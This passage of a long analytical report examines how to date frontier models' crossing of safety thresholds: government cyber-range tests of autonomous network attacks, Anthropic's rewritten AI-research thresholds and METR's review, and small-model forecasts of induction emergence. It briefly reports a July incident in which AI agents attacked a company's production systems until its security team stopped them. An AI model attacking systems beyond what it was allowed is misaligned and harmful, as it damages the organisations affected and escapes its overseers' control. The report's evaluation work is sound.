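July 13 is a plausible upper limit, but nobody has established it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, independently investigated why the models misbehaved in the incident, not whether any of them met the threshold. OpenAI stopped using the research model in July but kept the checkpoints in restricted storage, so its experts could in principle still test that model by giving it the same browser and operating system as Astra. A clear success would move the upper limit back to July or earlier.

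### The Institute's ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practicing attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the Institute's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The Institute reported that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

Anterola and colleagues' figure of six in ten matches a later test. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes a newer checkpoint of the same model, which also completed a second range that simulates an industrial control system. Both checkpoints were called Mythos Preview, but the older one succeeded in 30% of attempts and the newer one in 60%. With only ten attempts each, two equally capable checkpoints would show a gap at least this large in the newer one's favor nearly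 one time in five, so the results on this range alone don't prove that the newer checkpoint was better. But if a threshold required success in half of all attempts, these results would suggest that the older checkpoint was below it and the newer one above.

The Institute then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, the later model, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth.

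After eleven successes in eleven completed runs, the true success rate could still be as low as 76% at the 95% confidence level. Small samples matter little here because the results are so lopsided.

The conditions favored the models in some ways. The Institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, which is normal in a test of ability but means the results don't apply to the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The fastest run cost about $50 in computing and took 5 hours and 18 minutes, during which a real security team might have noticed an intruder.

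### What outside confirmation adds three months later

The Institute published its results 91 days after OpenAI's verdict. Until then, much of the public case for the Critical rating depended on tests that OpenAI had designed and run, and Irregular's results were more mixed. The Institute, a government body, designed its own test network and found that Astra could repeatedly compromise it. This makes it less likely that OpenAI misread its evidence, or that Astra was good only at the kinds of tasks OpenAI had chosen.

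Sol's failures are useful too, because they support the claim that Sol was below Critical. That claim had not been tested directly against a hardened target before. The failures are even more convincing if Sol had the same head start. The Institute's work makes both ends of the public bracket more trustworthy.

But the Institute's report doesn't change the earliest or latest possible date for the crossing, because OpenAI had released Astra three months before. A test in December can show what the model could do in September, but not whether an older model could have done the same in July. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record helps even less with the date, because that model came out after OpenAI had declared the crossing.

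To get an earlier date, the Institute would need older checkpoints. OpenAI could give it the research model, or versions of Astra saved during June and July, and the Institute could run each on Zero Energy. If a version from late June failed every time and one from mid-July succeeded every time, the Institute could date the first success on this range to within a few weeks.

### Can a range show "many hardened real-world critical systems"?

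No single range can show that a model meets the first Critical condition. Zero Energy is a simulation of one network. Testers would need many different ranges to support the word "many" in that condition, and they would still need evidence that success on those ranges carries over to working systems.

A range is better suited to testing the second condition. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, the AI Security Institute's paper, says that experts had reviewed the network's security design and that the network had no intentional route to compromise. To get in, a model must therefore find a path that the designers did not plan, which is a reasonable test of a novel strategy. It is harder to decide whether the network was "hardened". The Institute had earlier said that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive software and penalties for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has better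 controls than those ranges, but its lack of active defenders matters because an easily detected attack can succeed only if nobody is watching for it.

OpenAI's laboratory tests have the opposite weakness. The browser and operating system were real products with real protections, but each was only one component. A hospital or power company has many components, and its staff can disconnect a machine or reset passwords during an attack. Success against both a component and a simulated network makes a stronger case than either alone, but neither tested a model against a working critical system.

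The word "many" would be easier to test if OpenAI attached a number to it. On Sandbox Bench, for example, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets, or 45%, but with so few targets the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 68%. If the threshold were a third of an agreed list of hardened products, that result would not show whether Astra had passed it. The Sandbox Bench targets are also not critical systems, and OpenAI says it relies on other layers of security behind them. A longer list, fixed in advance and tested in secure copies, would give a clearer answer and make successive checkpoints comparable.

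Testers can't responsibly let a model attack working power grids or banks, so they will have to judge this part of the threshold indirectly. The July incident is the closest thing to a real test, because the agents attacked a company's production systems and its security team eventually stopped them. But it was an accident, and the evidence from it mainly concerns a model that OpenAI never designated as Critical.

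## Anthropic's autonomy and AI research thresholds: rewritten, and dated only in hindsight

OpenAI judged Astra by the definition of Critical it had published in April 2025, so the doubts about that crossing concern the models and the tests. For Anthropic's AI research threshold, the definition is also in doubt. The company has rewritten it repeatedly since 2023, and a model can be above the threshold in one version and below it in another. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the latest version, but based this finding on models it expected to build.

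Anthropic wants the threshold to identify the start of a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Progress could then outpace defenses against other dangers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

### From a set of tasks to a rate of progress

| In force from | What would meet the threshold | Models assessed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "50% aggregate success rate" on tasks that take an expert about 2 to 8 hours | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
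| October 2024 | Doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, now separate levels called AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 | Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 |
| February 2026 | Compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Claude Opus 4.6, in a Risk Report |
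| April 2026 | "Double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", plausibly because of automation | Claude Mythos Preview |
| July 2026 | The same doubling, measured also against the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much | Claude Mythos 5, Claude Mythos 5.2 |

The 2023 version concerned autonomy. Anthropic used a success rate on tasks to define early signs that a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. A model also met the definition if it would reach that rate with extra training and better tools costing less than 1% as much as its original training. A model could therefore be over the threshold before anyone had done the extra work needed to show it.

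In October 2024 Anthropic decided that abilities at this level didn't call for ASL-3 safeguards after all. It demoted the level to a milestone and added a threshold for AI research. "Effective scaling" in the new definition means growth in training computation, adjusted for better algorithms. The 2-to-8-hour tasks survived as a way to rule models out. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could clear a model of both research levels by showing that it couldn't do a wide range of software tasks of that length. (Anthropic calls this milestone a "checkpoint", which has nothing to do with a saved version of a model.)

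By July 2026, the definition no longer mentioned an entry-level researcher. Anthropic now considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. Nobody seems to think the first condition is close to being met, so the argument is about the second.

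Even a "doubling" of the pace depends on what the usual pace is taken to be. In 2024 Anthropic put dramatic acceleration at roughly a 1,000-fold increase in effective computation within a year. That is a doubling if the usual pace is about 32-fold a year, since 32 × 32 is about 1,000. The worked example in the 2026 policy starts from 9-fold a year, so a doubling is 81-fold. Growth of 300-fold in a year would exceed 81-fold but fall far short of 1,000-fold.

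In its July 2026 revision, Anthropic decided that AI does not cross the threshold by merely keeping progress at its earlier pace, because that pace may never start to increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models used to gain 16 points a year on some index. The easy improvements have run out, so models would now gain only 8 points a year without AI's help, but with it they still gain 16. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, which could have counted as a crossing under the April wording. In the same changelog, Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

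### The 2024 dispute over the tasks

Even the numerical definition of 2023 led to a dispute over its meaning. In 2024 a critic accused Anthropic of ignoring its own policy, which appeared to make a 50% success rate sufficient for ASL-3. Anthropic's evaluation report that May described the same score as a "yellow line", or warning mark. If it was only a warning, a model could reach it without triggering the safeguards.

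An Anthropic researcher replied that this was a difference in terminology. The company used "yellow line" for the score above which it could no longer rule out the dangerous ability. Another reader then found that the policy's appendix offered its five tasks as examples and placeholders, which Anthropic expected to change substantially. On this reading, the definition covered a type of task, not those five in particular. The critic withdrew the accusation on October 15, 2024, conceding that the policy was ambiguous and had not really contained the commitment.

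The answer matters a great deal for dating a crossing, though it didn't affect any verdict, because even the critic agreed that no model had reached the mark. If the five listed tasks were the definition, anyone with access to Anthropic's old models could run them today and find the first to reach 50%. If the definition was a type of task, somebody has to choose the tasks first, and easier tasks give an earlier date. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic admitted that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its latest tests without updating the policy. It thought the new tests were a stronger measure of the same standard.

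The scoring was also open to interpretation. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policies with government guidance, quotes the rule that Anthropic used for Claude 3. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the mark if it passed half the tasks. Under this rule, a model that succeeds once in ten attempts at three of the five tasks and never at the other two reaches the mark with three successes in 50 attempts, a success rate of 6%. Someone who took "50% aggregate success rate" to mean success in half of all attempts would conclude that the same model fell far short of it.

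Anthropic's scoring rule is more cautious than the plainer reading because it triggers early, but it could date a crossing a generation or more before the plainer reading would. IAPS also objects that this kind of threshold is hard to translate into a level of risk to society.

### Did Claude Mythos Preview double the pace?

A tester can score one model on a set of tasks, but a threshold defined by speed depends on a series of models. To calculate the speed, somebody has to choose an earlier model to measure from and a normal pace to compare it with.

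Anterola and colleagues show how this works for Claude Mythos Preview. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score and stays informative as long as some of them remain hard. Anthropic calculates its own version from a different set of benchmarks. The researchers read the scores off a chart in the model's system card, so the figures are approximate.

If C is a model's score and t its release date, the rate of progress between an earlier model and a later one is

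r = (C_later − C_earlier) / (t_later − t_earlier)

They calculate the normal pace from Claude 3 Opus (122 points) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138 points), a gain of 16 points in 357 days, or 16.36 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 161. The table gives their two results and adds a third row, calculated the same way from their reported scores.

| Measured from | Points gained | Days | Points a year | Multiple of the normal pace |
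|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (152) | 9 | 61 | 53.85 | 3.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (145) | 16 | 134 | 43.58 | 2.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138) | 23 | 407 | 20.63 | 1.26 |

Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold of five times the normal pace over at least three months. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so they treat the comparison with Opus 4.5 as the proper test. That comparison gives 2.66 times the normal pace, well below the threshold. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach five times.

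A threshold of twice the normal pace would reverse the conclusion from both of their results. But the third row, which covers a little over a year, would put the model back below the threshold. That row comes closest to Anthropic's definition of doubling, which is two years' worth of normal progress within one year. Applying the factor of 2 to a gap of two or four months would be a stricter test than the one in Anthropic's policy.

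The results differ so much because progress was uneven. On these scores, Anthropic's best models gained only seven points in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, about 0.57 times the normal pace, and then 16 points in less than five months. A long window averages the slow period with the fast one, so an acceleration shows up late. It shows up sooner in a short window, but one good model may then look like a trend.

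The measured pace also depends on which dates are used. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 45 days later with the same score, the pace measured from Opus 4.5 would have dropped to just under double. Anterola and colleagues warn that a company could delay a release to lower its measured pace. They would rather use the date a model became available inside the company, but companies often keep that date private.

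### One model under three definitions

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, a threshold set at the level of an entry-level researcher. The company added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that contained this threshold.

Opus 4.6 was probably over the threshold as defined in 2023. If it had been unable to do a wide range of 2-to-8-hour software tasks, Anthropic could have cleared it on that ground alone, without subjective assessments. This is an inference, and the 2023 tasks were supposed to be steps toward self-replication, not ordinary software work. But some observers thought Anthropic's models were about at that level as early as May 2025, when Opus 4 came out.

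Under the 2026 definitions, the answer depends on a single point in the score. Opus 4.6 gained seven points on Opus 4.5 in 73 days, which is 2.14 times the normal pace. If the true gain was six points, which is quite possible because the scores were read off a chart, the pace was 1.83 times normal. In any case, 73 days is far too short a period for Anthropic's test.

| Definition | Position of Claude Opus 4.6 | What follows for the crossing date |
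|---|---|---|
| 2023, half of the 2-to-8-hour tasks | Probably above | February 2026 or earlier |
| 2025, entry-level researcher | Below, in Anthropic's judgment | After February 2026 |
| 2026, double the rate of progress | Close to the line over 73 days | Undetermined |

Someone who asks when Anthropic crossed its threshold for autonomous AI could thus get a date in 2025, an earliest possible date in 2026, or no date, even if the company's view of what Opus 4.6 could do stayed the same.

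### OpenAI's indicators and the months of waiting

OpenAI also has a Critical level for AI that improves itself, with two indicators. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model bringing about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3, which would then take about four weeks.

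Nobody can confirm that a pace has lasted several months until those months are over. Suppose "several" means six and progress speeds up fivefold on January 1. By the end of March 31, an observer has recorded three fast months, and whether they are part of a crossing depends on April, May and June. If the pace holds, the observer can report the crossing on July 1. But the model responsible for the acceleration existed by January 1, so by the definition used here, the crossing happened at least six months before anyone could confirm it.

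Benchmark scores add a further delay. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the gains in a new model come from research done before that model was available to help. Fast improvement from one model to the next is therefore evidence about how useful the older model was in research, and the new model's contribution will show up only in its successor's scores.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the framework, estimates that roughly three years' worth of progress would take place during the wait, taking "several months" to mean six. At a constant five times the normal pace, six months would produce 5 × 6 = 30 months' worth of progress, or two and a half years. The total would be larger if the pace kept rising, as the critique expects. If "several" means three, the constant-pace figure is 15 months.

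The two rules allow similar amounts of extra progress, although OpenAI's factor of 5 sounds much laxer than Anthropic's factor of 2. A year at double speed adds 12 months of progress to the usual 12. Three months at five times the usual speed yield 15 months of progress instead of three, which also adds 12. Anterola and colleagues derive this equivalence and use it to argue that companies could share one threshold. The rules still give different dates, because a steady doubling would meet Anthropic's condition after a year but never meet OpenAI's.

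The critics also object that OpenAI has not defined a "generational" improvement or said how to recognize an equivalent one, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator. They would prefer that a developer halt when an independent body finds that its models have a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person two months. One advantage of a task-length threshold is that a single model can meet it on a particular day. But testers would need tasks that long and would have to know how long people take to do them.

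There is still a good case for waiting, because one rapid step might come from a larger computing budget, a lucky idea or a benchmark that happens to suit the new model. A company that halted development after every such step would lose a lot of time to false alarms and might soon stop taking alarms seriously. Anthropic's own record supports some patience. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company was fairly confident that its speedup in 2025 came from factors other than AI. A rule triggered by the first fast months would have signaled a feedback loop before there was much of one.

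Anterola and colleagues answer that faster progress deserves extra precautions whatever its cause, since the other risks grow with it. This is a persuasive reason to act early, but it doesn't help date the crossing of a threshold that mentions automation, because that date depends on why progress accelerated as well as how much.

### Anthropic's finding of November 2026

Anthropic had to decide both questions in the fall of 2026, while METR, an outside evaluator, observed. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal benchmark results, computing budgets and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

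METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's scores on its version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which comfortably includes Anthropic's factor of 2. The estimate varies more with the choice of method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

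METR was confident that growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. The speed and cause of the acceleration therefore both remain debatable, and more frequent benchmark tests would help determine only the speed.

Anthropic's public position changed quickly:

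| Date in 2026 | Position |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports an acceleration of less than a factor of 2 |
| November 2 | Anthropic warns investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed |
| November 9 | Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
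| November 10 | Anthropic determines that it has met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models |

The August figure was closer to the threshold of 2 than it appeared in the public report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares that report with a private version, whose figures implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private report as calling it "plausible" that the company exceeded 2 overall, although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. The measurement is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, yet that difference determined whether a model counted as having crossed the threshold.

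The last two entries in the table are compatible, though they look contradictory. Anthropic's policy requires it only to "observe or expect" a doubling, so it can meet the threshold when no existing model qualifies. The crossing itself would then still be in the future. That makes the November 10 finding a kind of early warning, although Anthropic presents it as a threshold met. Zinner notes that the company has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

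In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes from it that Anthropic had already met the condition. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. Under these views, the latest possible crossing date is in July, in October, or at some unknown point after November 9.

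A forecast avoids the delay that comes with benchmark trends. Anthropic has experienced this delay. It told investors on November 2 that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. But outsiders, who can check a benchmark score, can hardly check a forecast, especially when the company has redacted the forecasts for its future models.

Anthropic has also used ratings from its own models to estimate Claude's share of the work, which might seem a more direct measure. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a company post from September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

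The share of the work that Claude does is hard to convert into a rate of progress. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could also be smaller, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the progress, as Anthropic warns in its policy. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests that any estimate of acceleration will be out of date by the time a company publishes it.

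### New definitions and new evidence

A crossing date can change because someone learns more about the models or rewrites the threshold. Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 50% on a fixed list of tasks and dates the first crossing to June. If testers later discover that a scoring error hid a March model's passing score, the crossing happened by March and the June date was wrong. If the developer instead raises the threshold to 80%, June is still the right date for the old threshold, and the new one needs its own date.

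New evidence, such as the recount of the 2025 laboratory trial, moves the limits L and R around the same crossing date T. A new definition, such as Anthropic's move from tasks to AI research in October 2024, replaces T with the date of another event. The replacement of the placeholder tasks earlier in 2024 is harder to classify. Anthropic saw it as better evidence about the same standard, but anyone who took the listed tasks to be the definition would see a new threshold.

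When a threshold is defined by the speed of progress, new evidence about old models can change whether a new model is judged to have crossed it. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, progress accelerated less than it appeared to. In the Mythos calculation, raising only Opus 4.5's score, from 145 to 150, would reduce the multiple from 2.66 to 1.83 and put Mythos Preview below the factor of 2.

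Such corrections are likely, because evaluators keep having to replace their tests. By May 2026, METR's best-known measure, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, was close to its limit. Only a few of its tasks were still too hard for the best models, according to Anterola and colleagues. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warned that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. When evaluators add harder tasks, they should run the old models on them too, or the new test may make progress seem to speed up or slow down. The ECI appears fairly robust to such changes, since its slope over time depends little on which benchmarks go into it. But newer models may make better use of large computing budgets and improved tools, so a comparison with old scores can still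 mislead.

Critics complained in 2024 that Anthropic had replaced numbers with descriptions, which would make it easier to change the standard as models improved. They were right that outsiders can no longer check a verdict against a fixed score. But the numbers in the first policy belonged to tasks that Anthropic had called placeholders from the start, and keeping them would have given a clear date for an event that the company no longer considered dangerous. The entry-level researcher was a better description of the danger. Anthropic dropped it when it could no longer confidently rule out that a model had reached that level, in the same rewrite that described the "zone of ambiguity" around its biological threshold.

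Anthropic keeps a changelog and leaves every old version of the policy on its website, so readers can see how the wording changed, but they can't compare verdicts across versions in the same way. If the company also judged its current models by the old definition each time it introduced a new one, readers could see how much of a change in the crossing date came from the models and how much from the rewrite. This would take some extra testing, and the verdict under the old definition might well be "we can't tell". Even then, Anthropic would have recorded which definition it was using when it last clearly ruled out a crossing.

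## Small training runs, where the crossing can be watched

Anthropic's November finding depended on a rewritten definition, a benchmark trend and models that did not yet exist. Researchers can avoid these problems in very small models and date a crossing to within a few dozen training steps (updates of the model). In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 118 small language models on one consumer graphics card, recorded when a single ability appeared in them, and tried to predict each date in advance.

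### What Howe trained and what counted as a crossing

The ability is induction, or continuing a pattern that has appeared before. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model with this ability predicts C, because C followed A B the first time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes how models acquire it. Early in training, a model gets no benefit from the earlier A B and guesses from how common each token is. Then, within a short stretch of training, some of its attention heads (components that use information from earlier tokens) learn to find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next. These heads depend on simpler heads in an earlier layer, which pass along information about the token just before the current one.

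Howe's main experiment used 45 models and an artificial language in which passages often repeat. Thirty of the models differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Howe built the other 15 so that they could not acquire induction. Ten learned from the same language without the repetitions, and five had one layer instead of the two that induction needs.

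Howe defined the crossing using the copy advantage, a score that measures how much better a model predicts a sequence when it repeats. A model crossed when its score reached 2 nats in two tests in a row. (A nat is a unit of log probability, and a score of 2 nats means the model gives the right token about e² ≈ 7.4 times as much probability when the sequence repeats.) Howe had earlier set the threshold at half of each run's maximum score, but an outlier late in one run raised the maximum and distorted the crossing date. A fixed threshold avoids this, and researchers can apply it during the run.

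The 30 models crossed between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe's reported times are multiples of 25 steps, so each model was probably tested every 25 steps, which means more than 200 tests before it crossed. In that case, the gap between the last negative test (L) and the first positive test (R) is about 0.4% of the training up to that point.

### Building a forecast

To predict the crossing, Howe needed a signal inside the models that changes before their behavior does, and chose the simpler head's score. An alarm set at a score of 0.10 went off before the crossing in all 30 models, by a median of 975 steps. Models with later alarms also crossed later, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

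Two other methods gave less warning. An alarm based on training loss, the model's average prediction error, ranked the models just as well but gave a median of only 50 steps' warning, and it went off late in at least one run. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives an equation for when induction heads form, based on the amount of text a model processes at once. The equation gives the same answer for all 30 models because they all process the same amount.

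An alarm that always goes off would also precede every crossing, so Howe checked the 15 models that could not acquire induction and found no alarms. Howe then tried to make the alarm fail by using a language in which the previous token is useful for other reasons. The simpler head formed in all ten models that could not acquire induction, so all ten alarms were false. The same could easily happen with a dangerous ability, since many of the simpler abilities it depends on are also useful for ordinary work.

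The revised alarm sounded only when an added behavioral signal fired and the copy advantage had also begun to rise at the same test. The behavioral signal alone gave a brief false alarm in two of ten runs. The combined alarm had no errors in this language and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

Howe calibrated the forecast on 15 of the original 30 runs, and the resulting range contained the crossing in all the other 15. For the blind tests, Howe froze the rule, posted it publicly, trained new models and scored the forecasts once. Howe measured these forecasts from the simpler head's alarm.

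| New condition in the blind test | Forecast range for the crossing | Crossings inside the range | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider models, fewer repetitions | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A new learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm | 5 of 5 | None |

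The appropriate alarm did not go off in any of the project's 33 runs without the ability. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, at the 95% confidence level.

Howe also reports failed attempts, which involved 466 runs of models that first memorize their training examples and learn the general rule much later. In one group of runs, no alarm could keep its false alarm rate to 5%, because models that never learned the rule showed more apparent progress than models that were about to learn it. Another internal signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but a confirmation test showed that it was mostly detecting Howe's own changes to the training.

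### From a warning to a lead time

The fixed gap of 975 steps turned out to depend on the pace of training. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, the gap grew by a factor of 2.27, to about 2,200 steps. That is far outside the range of 825 to 1,125, so the first version of the rule would have failed. Halving the amount of text per step had a similar effect.

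The ratio was much steadier. In 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the way to the crossing, and always between 74% and 90%. Turned around, the crossing came at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, with a median of 1.19. If W is the step of the alarm and m the multiple, then

lead time = (m − 1) × W

If the alarm goes off at step 5,000, the crossing should come 550 to 1,800 steps later, with a central estimate of 950. At a hypothetical pace of 100 steps a day, that is 5.5 to 18 days.

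This range is 1,250 steps wide, about four times as wide as the fixed rule's, so it is easier to hit. Howe found the ratio after seeing the 80 runs, so the five runs at the new learning rate are its only blind test. It succeeded in all five, which is compatible with a rule that works as little as 55% of the time. The ratio has no accepted explanation, though Howe suspects that different abilities compete for the same training updates.

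### When the choice of metric creates the jump

Induction can appear so abruptly that the exact pass mark hardly matters. In Pythia, a family of small public models, Howe found a copy advantage of 0.022 nats at one checkpoint and 9.7 at the next one tested. Pass marks of 2 and 8 nats would both place the crossing between those two checkpoints. When an ability grows gradually, changing the pass mark can shift the crossing date by a lot.

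Some jumps come from how the test is scored. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) starts from a model that gets each token right with probability p. If an answer needs n correct tokens, the chance of getting all of them right is about pⁿ, which stays near zero for a long time as p rises and then climbs steeply. The same arithmetic applies to the AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack if every step is equally hard and independent of the others.

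| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

A tester who counts only complete attacks would see a sudden new ability, while one who measures success on single steps would see a gain of eight points. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic disappeared when they measured how far off each answer was. When they used more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero scored above chance.

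Later studies found jumps that remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models did no better than guessing on two sets of exam questions until their training loss fell to about 2.2. This held even when the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the right answer. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random seeds and found that the results fell into two clusters, success and failure, even with a smooth metric. Larger models were more likely to succeed. That likelihood can rise gradually, but someone who trains only one model of each size may see a jump. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

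Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects on more practical grounds that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, and that researchers may find the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump. For example, completing 90% of the steps needed to take over a network is of limited use to an attacker. A smooth metric therefore doesn't remove the crossing, but it can help warn of it if somebody chooses the metric beforehand.

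### What a frontier developer could copy

Howe could date the crossings because the test defined the threshold and the checkpoints were close together. Howe also repeated the runs and tested models that certainly lack the ability, such as one-layer models, to calibrate the warning and count its mistakes. If a one-layer model had passed, that would have shown that the test was measuring something else.

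| Condition | Howe's runs | Frontier developer with a capability threshold | Frontier developer with an uplift threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test defines the threshold | Copy advantage of 2 nats | Possible, with a fixed list of tasks and a pass mark | Impossible |
| Dense checkpoints | Probably one test every 25 steps | Possible for quick tests | Possible to save, but not to test with people |
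| Repeated runs | 30 seeds with the same settings | Realistic only for smaller models | Realistic only for smaller models |
| Known negatives | 33 runs without the ability | Partly possible, by removing training data | Hard to confirm without a trial |

An uplift threshold can't meet the first condition, because no test of the model alone can measure uplift. A developer with a capability threshold could meet the condition by using a fixed list of tasks, though the crossing date would be only as meaningful as those tasks.

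Developers could also test far more checkpoints than they do. Microsoft's policy, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, calls for a first-stage assessment during pre-training (the main stage of training), after pre-training and before release. Sparse checkpoints leave the date uncertain even for induction. In OLMo-2, a public model, Howe found the simpler head but no induction after 1 billion tokens, and induction after 21 billion, so the crossing could be anywhere in between. For one of three models that Xu (2026) studied, the first public checkpoint comes after about 20 billion tokens. If induction is already present at that checkpoint, its date is left-censored, meaning we know only that the crossing happened earlier.

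Dense testing can also show a model losing an ability and regaining it. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested whether a public model with 32 billion parameters would solve simple sums or copy a misleading pattern in the examples. It scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. A developer who tested only the middle checkpoint would find it below a 50% threshold and wrongly conclude that the crossing was still to come. The bracket L < T ≤ R therefore assumes that a model keeps an ability once it has it.

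It is unclear how often that assumption fails. Wen and colleagues chose tests that tempt a model into shortcuts, and scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, checked for reversals on their own tasks and found none. But chance did affect the date. When they trained each model size with ten seeds, the same ability appeared at different points in training, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. A developer that trains its largest model only once can date the crossing in that run, but can't tell how much earlier or later it would have come in another.

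Known negatives are difficult to make at a large scale. Barez and colleagues describe models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers removed texts related to biological hazards from the training data. These models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, so they might serve as negatives for a biology test. Removing data from a stronger model may achieve much less. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese developer took out hacking material before releasing the model. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

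Howe lists "frontier applicability" under "Not established". The experiments cover one ability, induction, in two-layer models, and researchers already knew which internal change comes before it. For most dangerous abilities, nobody knows of such a precursor. Barez and colleagues add that nearly all evidence of internal changes preceding new behavior is retrospective, because researchers study the finished model and then look for the signal in older checkpoints. Howe's blind tests are an exception, but only for induction.

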